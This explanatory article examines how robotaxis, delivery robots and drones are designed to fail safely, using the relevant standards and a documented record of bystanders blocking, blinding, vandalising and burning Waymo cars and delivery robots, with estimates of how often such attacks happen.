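# Safe failure of robotaxis, delivery robots and drones under deliberate physical attack by bystanders

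## What safe failure means, and why a deliberate attacker upsets it

Safe failure means designing a machine so that a breakdown endangers as few people as possible. For a vehicle, that usually means stopping. Robotaxis (self-driving taxis), delivery robots and delivery drones depend on safe failure because they work among the public with no human on board to take over. Some people block, kick, burn, cover or shoot at these machines, and a machine that stops when something goes wrong gives them an advantage.

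In 2024 two men stood in front of a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco and harassed its passenger, Amina Green. The car idled while they blocked its way. Green later wrote that she had felt "like a sitting duck", according to *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, a New York Times story reprinted by The Star. During an attack in the same city in January 2026, Waymo told riders that it would not direct their car away while someone stood nearby.

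A bystander is anyone near a machine who neither rides in it nor operates it. An attacker is a bystander who deliberately tries to trap, damage or disable the machine or to threaten its passengers. Most bystanders are harmless, and a false alarm occurs when a machine treats a harmless one as an attacker.

### The definitions

Four standards supply most of the vocabulary for automated road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) defines its terms. ISO 21448 (ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022) covers vehicles that work as built but perceive or decide badly. UL 4600, from the American standards body UL (2023), sets out how a developer should argue that an autonomous product is safe. J3016 (SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*,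 2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, and Levels 4 and 5 need no human to step in.

ISO 26262, as reproduced in FAME's *Safe state* (2025), defines a safe state as an operating mode after a failure "without an unreasonable level of risk". For example, a lift that has stopped between floors with its brakes clamped is in a safe state. But a safe state does not have to be a standstill. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a software maker's guide to the standard, gives degraded operation and even normal operation as examples, alongside switched-off modes.

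Engineers call a design fail-safe if a failure leads to a safe state, usually a stop. Railway air brakes, for example, come on when they lose pressure. A fail-operational design keeps enough function after a failure to finish the task or reach a safer place, as when a twin-engined airliner loses one engine and flies on to an airport. The ISO 26262 vocabulary defines neither term. Its nearest term to fail-operational is "emergency operation", a mode that keeps the vehicle safe from the reaction to a fault until it reaches a safe state. Engineers specify how long that mode can last before the risk becomes unreasonable, and the vehicle must still reach a safe state within that time.

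Graceful degradation means losing abilities such as speed, range or tasks in steps instead of all at once. A phone with a low battery dims its screen and suspends background work long before it shuts down. ISO uses the plainer term "degradation" for a state with reduced functionality, reduced performance or both. J3016's version is a "limp-home mode", in which the car can still drive, but only at limited speed or with fewer manoeuvres.

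The most important term for robotaxis is the minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes it as where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. At Levels 4 and 5, the automated system must be able to reach this condition by itself, either after a failure or when it leaves its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. The vehicle may stop in its lane, on the shoulder or back at the depot. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, contrasts a car that pulls onto the hard shoulder after a minor sensor fault with a slow urban shuttle that stops at once when its forward lidar (a laser range sensor) is damaged.

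Green's car was probably in none of these conditions. It had not failed, and city cars routinely encounter people standing in the road, so it yielded. An attacker can therefore keep a robotaxi from leaving either by obstructing a working car or by damaging it until it can no longer drive, and a remedy for one kind of attack may not help against the other. The Star also reports a case of the second kind from 2024, when a San Francisco man tried to cover the sensors of a stopped car with passengers inside and effectively disabled it.

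### Why faults and attacks differ

ISO defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a whole system to fail. Many faults arise by chance. Nobody can predict a single random failure with certainty, but the rate of such failures may be predictable, according to *Random Failure*, an entry in IADC's drilling-industry lexicon.

The failure rate, written λ, is the probability density of failure at a given moment divided by the probability that the part has survived until then. ISO 26262 assumes that λ is constant, so the probability of surviving for a time t is e^(−λt). Ansys counts failures per billion hours. If a part fails 100 times per billion hours, and each of a fleet's 1,000 cars drives 5,000 hours a year, the operator should expect half a failure in the fleet's five million hours each year. The operator can then decide whether that is tolerable or whether the part needs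 a backup.

An operator with enough incident reports could estimate the number of attacks per million trips, as it can for mechanical failures. But the attack rate would vary with the district, the hour and the public mood. Unlike the failure rate of a worn bearing, it could also rise as people learn about weaknesses in the car's design. If a video shows that standing in front of a robotaxi traps its riders, more people may try it.

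A deliberate attacker also undermines backups. If two cameras each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in ten billion, but only if the failures are independent. In what ISO calls a common cause failure, a single event disables several parts; its example is water that floods a compartment and ruins two control units. Engineers guard against such failures by separating parts physically or by using different kinds of part for the same job. An attacker can cause them on purpose by looking for whatever the backups share, and can keep going until the last backup fails.

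Researchers who model an attacker tend to limit what that attacker can reach. *REVIVE* (Choudhry and Das, 2026) describes a system for restoring images from vandalised cameras. It assumes an attacker who can obstruct one lens but cannot compromise any other sensor or alter the software. When the restored image is unreliable, the car falls back on its other sensors, degraded driving or a safe stop. These fallbacks are sensible for a dirty lens, but a safe stop achieves the attacker's goal if the attacker wants the car to stop.

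Stopping protects people from a vehicle's own motion, and J3016's definition of the minimal risk condition refers to the risk of a crash. If a man is beating on the window, stopping does not remove any of that danger, and it takes away the passenger's means of escape.

ISO 26262 also rates hazards partly by controllability, the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. They can include passengers and anyone near the vehicle. In an attack, one of these people is trying to cause harm, and Waymo's software does not let riders take the wheel.

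### What the standards say about vandalism

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. It does not mention vandalism or sabotage, and it excludes fire unless a malfunction directly caused it, which leaves out arson.

ISO 21448 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and a table in its introduction extends this to misuse by "other road participants", which could include a pedestrian who blocks a car for fun. But the standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which it calls feature abuse. Whether trapping a robotaxi counts as misuse or abuse is open to argument. The same table assigns attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, but has no separate row for physical vandalism.

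Only UL 4600 addresses the matter directly. Its scope includes foreseeable abuse, "physical attacks (e.g., physical sensor damage)" and malicious physical acts by occupants, pedestrians and others. The developer has to consider such events and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the car does not have to keep driving under attack. In one of the standard's examples, a developer may argue that a car caught in unexpected snow can stop in its lane, and that snow is so rare locally that occasional stops are tolerable. A developer could try the same argument for attacks, but it would depend on how often attacks happen, which attackers can change.

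UL 4600 also excludes two subjects that become urgent in an attack. The first is ethical issues, including how to compare the severity of different losses, so the standard offers no way to weigh a rider's safety against an attacker's. The second is the overall safety of remote driving, in which a person at a distance steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle directly. (In remote assistance, staff only advise the vehicle, and its own software keeps control.) A developer who planned to have a remote driver extract a trapped car would need a different standard to judge whether the remote driving was safe.

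SAE International intends J3016 as a set of descriptions and imposes no requirements through it. The two ISO standards apply to series-production road vehicles, so they do not cover pavement robots or drones. A company can therefore follow most of this literature without having to decide what its machine should do when somebody attacks it.

### Whose interests conflict

The standards also differ over which losses count. Koopman and Widen (2024) compare their definitions in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. Harm in ISO 26262 means physical injury to people, whereas a loss in UL 4600 can also be damage to property or the environment, or injury to animals. A mob that burns an empty robotaxi without hurting anyone has therefore caused no harm as ISO 26262 defines it.

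At least five parties have something at stake:

- Passengers want to escape injury, though they disagree about how. One rider from the January 2026 attack wants Waymo to intervene when a hostile person threatens its customers. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, an author whom five men surrounded in Los Angeles, felt safer in a locked car than with a driver who might have panicked.
- The attacker can die under the wheels. Nothing in the ISO definition of harm excludes people who brought the danger on themselves, and Koopman and Widen add to their own proposed definition that blame has no bearing on whether a loss occurred.
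- Other people nearby may be watching, helping or merely walking past. They stand in the path of any escape, and they bear the cost of false alarms.
- Other traffic needs the road. Koopman and Widen cite 74 San Francisco Fire Department reports of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents had injured anyone, but they delayed crews and took up their attention.
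- The owner wants its property intact, its service running and its customers willing to return.

Koopman and Widen's broader complaint is that a vehicle can act safely in a narrow sense, by hitting nothing, while it pushes risk onto everyone else. In an attack, the passengers may bear that risk too. If the car is empty, the case for moving near a person is weak, because moving mostly protects property and the flow of traffic. If the car has riders, their safety competes directly with that of the people outside.

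### Three machines, three kinds of stop

| Machine | Who is aboard | Harm it can do | Whether it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Often passengers | About two tonnes of car can kill | Yes, but a stop can block traffic and hold riders beside an attacker |
| Delivery robot | Nobody | Small pavement models can trip or bruise people | Yes, almost anywhere, though it may obstruct a pavement or crossing |
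| Delivery drone | Nobody | Its rotors or its fall can injure people | Only after landing |

A small delivery robot is the easy case ethically, though not commercially, because it can stop and the owner bears the loss. Larger robots that use the road are more like an empty robotaxi. Shutting down is dangerous for a drone, because cutting the power in flight makes it fall on whoever is below. It has to be fail-operational at least until it reaches the ground, whatever an attacker does. The robotaxi is the hardest case because it is the only one of the three that both carries people, whom stopping can expose to an attacker, and is heavy enough to kill someone if it moves.

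What any of these machines should do depends partly on whether a car or a remote operator can recognise an attack in time, and on what still works after damage to sensors, tyres or battery. There are four competing views. One is that a machine should hold still whenever a person is near, attacker or not, because no software can be trusted to move safely among people at close quarters. Another is that a robotaxi should protect its passengers by driving them away from an attacker when it can do so without hitting anyone. A third is that companies and the authorities should concentrate on deterring attackers, so that fewer machines are attacked. The last is that operators should keep machines away from the places and times in which attacks are likely, for instance with a geofence, a software boundary that keeps vehicles out of an area.

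## Attacks on robotaxis and how the cars behaved

People were already attacking self-driving cars when the cars still carried backup drivers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began testing vans with trained drivers on board in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in 2016. By the end of 2018, police in one suburb, Chandler, had documented more than 20 incidents in two years, according to KGOU's *Why Phoenix Area Residents Are Attacking Waymo's Self-Driving Fleet* (2019), a radio interview with newspaper reporter Ryan Randazzo.

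### Arizona, 2017 to 2020

People in Chandler threw rocks at Waymo's vans on at least four occasions, The Independent reported, and others yelled at the vans, chased them or forced them off the road. One October, a man walked out of a park and slashed the tyres of a van that had stopped at an intersection. A test driver reported that a man had aimed a gun at the vehicle as it passed his driveway. Waymo's employees also faced knives and a pipe, according to KTAR News' *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019).

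The Waymo vans in these Chandler cases had a human on board who could drive them away, so the cases show little about how a car behaves alone. They do show that one persistent person can harass several vehicles. In June 2018, a week after an incident in neighbouring Tempe, the driver of a white PT Cruiser harassed two Waymo vehicles in Chandler. Phoenix New Times reported that an officer who watched Waymo's video saw him make faces and then swerve into another lane "without regard for other traffic". In 2020 another man spent a whole day following the vans to egg several of them, according to The Truth About Cars' *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (2021).

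### Traffic cones in San Francisco, 2023

By 2023, Waymo and its rival Cruise were running driverless taxis in San Francisco. That summer, a protest group called Safe Street Rebel immobilised some of the cars with traffic cones to show how easily they failed. One organiser told KQED that cones were hardly necessary to show this. Dozens of the cars had recently gathered in a residential cul-de-sac and clogged the street on their own.

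A cone does no lasting damage to a car, but Cruise complained in a statement to Fortune (2023) that the protests stopped traffic and interrupted food deliveries and free rides for night workers.

Around the same time, a more dangerous attacker, a man with a hatchet, chased several Cruise taxis around the city, sometimes while passengers were inside (Mathews, 2025, *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*).

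### San Francisco, 2024

On a Saturday night in early February 2024, Robert Moreno and his husband were a couple of minutes into a Waymo ride when someone tried to cover the car's sensors. The traffic light turned green, but the car did not drive off. It was pouring, and the couple could not tell whether it was safe to get out. Moreno tapped the support button, and Waymo's staff talked to them. Minutes later the person walked away, and nobody was hurt.

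Waymo told the couple afterwards that riders should stay inside during an attack until a member of its team arrives, unless they urgently need to leave. In *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* (Pena, 2024), Scott Moura, who directs a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, compared blocked sensors to a blindfold on a human driver. By that comparison, the car was right not to drive off, since few people would want a blindfolded driver to do so.

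A week later, on 10 February, a crowd destroyed an empty Waymo in Chinatown during the Lunar New Year celebrations. The car was travelling along Jackson Street at about 9 pm when 10 to 15 people surrounded it, according to KTVU's *Waymo autonomous vehicle vandalized, set on fire in San Francisco*. They broke a window and threw a firework inside, which set the car alight. Onlookers cheered, according to Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco*. The fire injured no one, but the city's mayor, London Breed, said it could have spread through one of San Francisco's densest neighbourhoods.

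In June somebody slashed tyres on Waymo cars across the Tenderloin district. Prosecutors charged a woman with 17 counts of vandalism, and investigators relied on footage from the cars' cameras, according to KQED's *Suspect in 17 Waymo Tire-Slashings Was Caught by Robotaxis' Cameras, Investigators Say*. She pleaded not guilty. Nine of the 17 incidents took place within eight hours on one day, based on the timings in IoT World Today's *17 Self-Driving Taxis Vandalized, Alleged Tire Slasher Charged*.

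A bystander suffered the worst known injury in this record on 5 July 2024. At about one in the morning, a man stood in front of a Waymo with a passenger inside, banged on its bonnet and dared it to react. The Star's *Man brutally beats bystander after standoff with driverless car, US cops say* (2024) quotes him shouting "Give me something to work with" in a video that police released. The bystander, who was filming, told him to let the car go. The attacker then beat him, fracturing his skull and leaving him with life-threatening injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man filmed in S.F. yelling at Waymo car* (2024).

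No one can know whether the beating would have happened if the car had got away sooner. But a trapped car gives other people a reason to step in, and they do so without locked doors to protect them.

That autumn brought a run of videos from inside stopped cars:

- Vandals surrounded a Waymo and painted graffiti on it while a man and his dog sat inside. The car "dutifully held position", as The Autopian put it. In another video from 2024, three women screamed as vandals spray-painted their taxi.
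- The two men who blocked Amina Green's car asked for her phone number while she told them to move, according to 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic*.
- Men jumped on and off a stopped Waymo. Its female passengers got out in response and then found themselves locked out, according to the bystander who filmed the scene.
- A man tried the door handle of a Waymo that had stopped at a traffic light, then knocked on the window. The rider yelled at him to go away. He pulled out a knife, waved it around for a moment, shrugged and left.

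Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* covers the knife incident and the women who were unable to get back in. Gazetteer SF also looked for robotaxi passengers who had been violently assaulted or robbed, and found none at the time. Letting riders leave seems like an easy remedy, but the women's experience shows its risk, because the doors that had kept the men out then kept the women out too.

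### Los Angeles and San Francisco, 2025

In June 2025, protests against federal immigration raids turned violent in downtown Los Angeles. People climbed on Waymo cars, smashed their windscreens and set some on fire. The attacks damaged at least six cars, and the fires destroyed some of them. Mathews reports that the passengers had got out before the vandalism began and that no rider or employee was hurt. She adds that the Waymos may simply have been in the way rather than singled out.

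On the Monday, as the protests continued, Waymo removed its vehicles from downtown but kept operating elsewhere in the city. Police warned people to stay away because burning batteries give off toxic gases. Analysts estimated that each car cost $150,000 to $200,000, so the total loss of six cars would have cost about $1 million.

In August San Francisco prosecutors charged one man, Walker Reed Quinn, over four incidents in the South of Market district. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) sets out the allegations:

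| Date in 2025 | Alleged attack |
|---|---|
| 4 July, 8:52 a.m. | Dived onto the bonnet and covered the roof sensors |
| 29 July, 9:09 a.m. | Damaged the tyres and a wing mirror |
| 29 July, 9:35 a.m. | Damaged the roof sensor and a wiper on another car |
| 11 August, 2:40 p.m. | Stamped on the windscreen until it caved in, with a passenger inside |

Quinn was already on release in other felony cases, one of which also involved a damaged Waymo. A viewer's video in KTVU's *Man vandalizes Waymo, whacks car with belt in San Francisco* (2025) may show the last of the four attacks, since it comes from the same district and reached the station on the same day. In the video, the car stops, a man climbs onto the bonnet and smashes the windscreen, and traffic backs up behind the car for several minutes.

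About three weeks later, a crowd in the city's Marina District cheered as men climbed on top of a Waymo at around two in the morning. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) describes three Waymos stalled at one point. Somebody called the police. The crowd may have directly trapped only one of the three, since one trapped car can hold up others on a blocked street.

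### Two attacks on riders in 2026

In January 2026, a man attacked a Waymo that was taking Doug Fulop, a technology worker, and two other people home from a night out in San Francisco. The man crossed the street in front of the car, doubled back and began screaming. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. He also tried the doors, but they had locked, so staying inside seemed safer than running.

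The passengers called the emergency services and Waymo's support line. Support staff stayed on the phone and told them they would be all right with the doors locked, but would not direct the car away while someone was standing so close. After about six minutes, some people nearby began to cheer the attacker on, which distracted him, and he stepped far enough away for the car to drive off. Police arrived shortly afterwards. The New York Times reviewed a police report that matched Fulop's account, according to The Star.

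The three passengers got away because a hostile crowd happened to draw the man off. Neither the support staff nor the police ended the attack. The car left as soon as it had room, so it had been in working order throughout.

Fulop was physically unhurt but thought he had been lucky. The man kept switching between windows, and Fulop was sure the man would have broken through if he had concentrated on one. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and now plans to avoid it at night unless the company changes its policy.

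Late on the night of 9 May 2026, Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat of a Waymo stopped at a traffic light on an otherwise empty road in the Marina District when two men approached. One grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed where it was, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). The men climbed on the car and smashed its windows. Watson asked remote support to move the car, but support declined.

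The attack lasted about ten minutes. Barmann (2026) recounts in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Watson could not sound the horn and that the windscreen shattered in front of him. He believed the men were going to kill him. Afterwards he reported a possible cut from the glass and went into therapy.

Both summaries are based on a single San Francisco Chronicle story, which relied on Watson's own account. Neither explains why the men stopped. The car's cameras would have recorded the attack, but Waymo refused to give Watson the footage. Police classified the case as "malicious mischief".

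The author Anders Sorman-Nilsson had a much better experience in Los Angeles, although his car behaved the same way. Five men on e-bikes surrounded it and forced it to stop, then banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. After about five minutes they gave up and rode away. He found it reassuring that the car's many cameras were recording them, and he thought a human driver might have made him hand over his wallet.

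His attackers seem to have wanted something from him, and the locked doors kept them from getting it, with little harm to him. Fulop's attacker was enraged by the car itself and by anyone who paid to ride in it. Waiting works against a thief who fears cameras and witnesses, but an angry man with an approving audience has less reason to leave. Locked doors also protect a passenger only as long as the windows hold, as they did for Fulop but not for Watson.

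Attacks continued over the summer. In the mid-afternoon of 11 July, a man climbed on top of a Waymo in East Hollywood and pulled devices off its roof. Police arrested him without further trouble, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

### Denver, autumn 2026

Waymo opened to the public in Denver in September 2026, and one man began attacking its cars almost immediately. He blocked them with his own car and with traffic cones, threw eggs at them and drove away. Waymo has counted at least 30 such incidents, and one of its investigators reported seven of them to the police, according to the press report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026).

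His identity and motive are unknown. His car belongs to a company that supplies vehicles to Lyft drivers, so he may be a driver worried about losing his livelihood, as Tangermann (2026) suggests in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*.

None of the cars suffered permanent damage. Waymo had to take them out of service temporarily and spent about $2,000 on cleaning, or less than $70 per episode if that covers all 30. As of 3 December, the police had not identified the man, and prosecutors doubted that he had committed a crime, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

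### Trapping, blinding, breaking and burning

The attacks trapped, blinded, broke or burned the cars. A trapped car can still drive but has no clear way out. A blinded car has lost its view through one or more sensors. A broken car has lost parts such as tyres, glass or mirrors, and a burned car is usually a total loss. Many attackers did more than one of these things, so the table sorts each case by its most serious effect. Graffiti and eggs count as trapping because in those cases the car stayed where it was and got dirty.

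| Effect | Riders aboard | Car empty, or riders not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Trapping | July 2024 standoff; Green; graffiti, knife and lock-out cases of 2024; Sorman-Nilsson; Fulop | Marina crowd, 2025; Denver, 2026 |
| Blinding | Moreno, 2024 | Cone protests, 2023; 4 July 2025 |
| Breaking | 11 August 2025; Watson, 2026 | Tyre slashings, 2024; 29 July 2025; East Hollywood, 2026 |
| Burning | None | Chinatown, 2024; Los Angeles, 2025 |

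In all of these cases, the cars seem to have followed the same rule of stopping for a person close by and staying stopped until the way was clear. No car appears to have hit an attacker or an onlooker, even though several of the attackers were standing against the car or on top of it.

The rule worked best when the car was empty. Slashed tyres cost money to repair, but moving the car while somebody crouched beside a wheel could have killed them. Nobody has reported injuries from the burned cars, though a fire in a crowded street can easily hurt someone. The later section on damaged batteries covers this danger.

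Stopping was also right for the blinded cars. Moreno and his husband had a frightening few minutes, but driving on with a blocked view might have hit the person beside the car or another vehicle. Any improvement would have to come from keeping or restoring the car's view so that it could drive away safely.

When riders were trapped in cars, the attackers eventually left or moved away, and none of the riders in the table's first row reported a physical injury. But the attackers decided how long each incident lasted. Waymo's staff talked to the riders in the Moreno and Fulop cases but could not shorten either incident. In the July 2024 standoff, the rule kept the car from harming the attacker but did not help the bystander.

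The rule did worst when people broke into, or tried to break into, an occupied car. Watson sat still for ten minutes while the barrier between him and two violent men broke apart. Driving away would also have been most dangerous in this case, because one man was holding the bumper and another was climbing on the car, and either could have been killed. Under a better policy, the car would have had to act before the men reached it.

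That would not have been easy, because the cars in several of these cases had already stopped for an ordinary reason. Watson's car, Moreno's car and the one that the man with the knife approached were all at traffic lights, so the attackers only had to be standing nearby when the lights changed.

There is no recorded case of a fire in a car with riders still inside. In Los Angeles, the passengers had left in time. If a crowd set fire to an occupied car, waiting behind locked doors could be fatal. Nobody has yet died this way, but that is little evidence of how a car or its remote staff would respond.

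### How often attacks happen

Nobody seems to have published a rate of attacks on robotaxis. Waymo called them "extremely rare" in Arizona in 2019 and "exceedingly rare" in 2024, and described Fulop's as a "rare occurrence" in 2026. The company does publish crash rates, broken down by city. It reports 0.05 crashes per million miles in which an airbag deploys in its own vehicle, against 1.06 for human drivers in the same places.

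By Stumpf's figures, Waymo's cars now drive about 4 million miles a week without a driver, so the whole fleet covered at most about 48 million miles between the start of September and the first press reports about Denver in late November. The 30 eggings, all by one man in one city, therefore come to at least 0.6 per million miles. As a rough comparison, that is about 12 times the rate at which the national fleet has crashes that set off an airbag, though an egging is much less serious.

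If the allegations are true, three repeat attackers, the Tenderloin tyre slasher, Quinn and the Denver egger, account for 51 attacks, far more than all the other cases since 2024 described above. Attacks therefore come in bursts, as when nine cars had their tyres slashed in eight hours, and may stop altogether when police arrest one person. ISO 26262, by contrast, assumes that random faults occur at a constant rate.

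A rider's chance of being caught in an attack is probably small. Waymo provided 15 million trips in 2025, and the cases above include one or two attacks on riders that year. If there were two, and news outlets reported only one in 20 such attacks, the true number would be 40, or about 2.7 per million trips. Someone who took two trips a week would then face a chance of roughly one in 3,600 each year. The one-in-20 figure is a guess, and if the real share were half that, the risk would be twice as high.

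An average like this also hides large differences between riders. Fulop, Watson, Moreno and the passenger in the July 2024 standoff were all travelling at night in San Francisco. The risk is probably much lower than average for someone who takes a robotaxi to work in the Phoenix suburbs, and higher for someone who leaves bars in the Marina at two in the morning.

Official records do little to improve on these guesses, because police and company files can each omit most of the incidents in the other. In Chandler, a detective counted at least 21 attacks, while Waymo told KTAR News that only a handful had merited a report to the police. In Denver, by contrast, Waymo knew of at least 30 episodes but had reported seven.

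The Chandler figures give a minimum rate of incidents. Waymo had about 600 vehicles at the time, according to CBS News' *Waymo's self-driving cars have faced slashed tires, thrown rocks*. If all of them had driven in Chandler for the full two years, the rate would be one police-recorded incident per 57 vehicle-years. The real rate was higher, because not every vehicle was there all the time. But a single rate has little meaning when the incidents ranged from shouting to pointing a gun.

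Police categories also make these attacks hard to find in records. Police recorded Watson's case as malicious mischief, which is a property offence. A researcher searching for assaults on passengers would miss it, and one searching for vandalism could not easily tell it from a report of a scratched door.

Collision reports leave out even more. When The Frisc examined California's rules in 2026, Waymo did not have to report most incidents involving its cars in fully autonomous mode to the state, although the rules were due to change that year. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, collects its own crash reports, but these cover collisions, so they don't include attacks such as standing in front of a car or painting its doors.

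Even when an attack leads to a federal report, outsiders may not be able to recognise it. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15723* (2026) contains a July 2026 report of an ordinary collision with another car in San Francisco. The public version gives the month, time of day and car's speed but redacts the date and street names. If a vandalism report had the same redactions, a reader would struggle to match it to a news story or police file.

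San Francisco's emergency services also kept tallies, but of robotaxis causing trouble for their crews rather than people interfering with robotaxis. Fortune cites the fire chief's figure of 66 such incidents between May 2022 and the summer of 2023.

The remaining sources are news stories and riders' videos, which over-represent long, violent or strange attacks. They probably miss many brief ones, such as a man blocking a car for 20 seconds, so the typical attack may be much milder than those described here. All the cases come from the United States, and most involve Waymo. In mid-2025 it was the only company with commercial robotaxi services in several American markets, so its prominence reflects the size of its fleet and is no evidence that other companies' cars would handle attacks better.

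The number of attacks will probably grow with the fleet even if the rate stays the same. Phil Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher, told Gazetteer SF in 2024 that the danger to riders was "a scaling issue" and that he expected it to become more pressing as companies went from hundreds of cars to thousands. Waymo tripled its number of trips in 2025.

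## Attacks on delivery robots

People also attack the small wheeled robots that carry meals and groceries along pavements. Because nobody rides in them, the danger to people comes mainly after an attack, when a broken robot may obstruct pedestrians, cyclists or drivers.

### How a pavement robot works

Delivery robots weigh between 20 and 250 kg, according to *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues, 2024). Kiwibot, which began delivering to students at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017, built some of the lightest. Its robots weigh about 20.5 kg empty and travel at up to 2 mph, according to Muhlenberg College's *What is Kiwibot?* Avride's robots for Uber Eats reach 5 mph, and Serve Robotics' latest model reaches 11 mph.

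The harm a moving object can do in a collision depends largely on its kinetic energy, ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. An empty Kiwibot at full speed has about 8 joules, a 250 kg robot at Serve's top speed would have about 3,000, and a two-tonne car at 25 mph has about 125,000. Some delivery robots could therefore hit a person with several hundred times as much energy as others.

Even working robots occasionally hurt people. At Arizona State University, a Starship Technologies robot abruptly changed direction and knocked over and injured an employee, according to a police report in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. In March 2026, one of Serve's robots broke through the glass wall of a Chicago bus shelter, according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*.

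Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors for 2025, describes the robots' typical working day. They leave a depot in the morning, collect orders from restaurants and return at night to recharge. Customers open the locked cargo box with an app or a code. Remote supervisors follow the robots by video and help them at junctions or when they cannot find a way through, and one supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once. If a robot breaks down or runs out of power, a nearby employee goes out to repair or collect it.

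Almost anything an attacker does to a Serve delivery robot leaves it stationary. Serve has programmed its robots to slow down or stop when a pedestrian approaches from any direction. If a supervisor's command would cause a collision, the robot overrides it and stops. Mechanical brakes also stop the robot if its power, electronics or computer fails. If someone lifts a robot or tips it over, it cannot drive because its wheels are off the ground.

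In Philadelphia in 2026, a group of children surrounded a delivery robot and stopped it. A passer-by shooed them away, and the robot continued over the next crossing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?* It was undamaged and upright, so it needed only a clear path. If it had been lying on its side, a remote supervisor could have seen the problem but would probably have had to send someone to set it upright.

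### How often people attack robots

The best-known figure comes from Felipe Chávez, Kiwibot's chief executive, who said in an interview for The Bold Italic's *Why Do I Want to Kick Those Cute Little Food-Delivery Robots?* that about 1,600 of the company's 80,000 completed deliveries in Berkeley, or 2%, had led to reports of vandalism. The interview probably dates from December 2019, since it took place shortly before the winter break and The New York Times' *Burrito Delivered by Bot, as Long as Students Don’t Trap It* (2019) gave the total as more than 60,000 deliveries that November.

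Wilkins, in *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism*, gives the price of a Kiwibot as $2,500 and concludes that the damage adds up quickly. The 1,600 incidents cannot each have destroyed a robot, which would have cost $4 million, because Kiwibot had built only a little over 400 robots even after 150,000 orders. Most of the incidents must have left the robot usable or repairable. If one in 100 had destroyed a robot, the company would have lost 16 robots worth $40,000 in total, or 50 cents per delivery.

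Berkeley was probably unusually hostile to robots. According to The Spoon's *How's My Programming?*, Chávez called it "a war zone" and blamed anti-technology feeling and drunk students, among other things. Some people may have been responsible for more than one of the 1,600 incidents, because Chávez had to meet with high school skateboarders who had repeatedly harassed the robots.

Serve reports a lower rate. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, said in April 2026 that fewer than 1% of 100,000 trips had problems. In Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026), he and a manager at the rival company Coco said abuse was too rare to be a material business risk or a notable cost.

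Both companies have an interest in playing the problem down, and even common attacks can be financially immaterial to a company like Serve. Serve had about 2,050 robots in 44 cities at the end of March 2026 (Kataria, 2026, *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*), and it lost $101.4 million in 2025. If vandals had destroyed 100 of its robots that year, and each cost about $10,000, as Avride's do, the damage would have been $1 million, or about 1% of that loss.

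Attacks can begin soon after delivery robots arrive in a city. Avride's robots arrived in Philadelphia in March 2026, and within weeks a pedestrian had sat on one during a delivery and somebody else had written "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it. Then, at about midnight on a Saturday, a passing trolley's security cameras recorded someone kicking over a robot that had been in the city for 18 days. The robots were supposed to finish work at 10 p.m., and Uber did not explain why this one was still out.

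The police did not investigate either incident but said that vandals could face criminal mischief charges, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026). Avride later told the newspaper that the level of vandalism in the city was not exceptional compared with other cities, and that the robots were attracting more attention there because they were new.

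Soon after the Philadelphia attacks, vandals in Sheffield, England, painted "off our streets" on two of Starship's robots. Starship reported the damage to the police. Wilkins also describes videos of two men throwing a robot into a bush in Leeds and of a robot broken open in Los Angeles.

Field studies show less hostility than filmed incidents alone, because they also record ordinary encounters. In the research that Yu and colleagues review, most people in a Utrecht park ignored a prototype robot. In Aachen, Germany, children explored a robot with curiosity, while some adults resented its presence on the pavement. People in Tallinn, Estonia, and in Pittsburgh voluntarily freed stuck robots. On a university campus in Arizona, people had to change course to avoid colliding with robots that were working normally.

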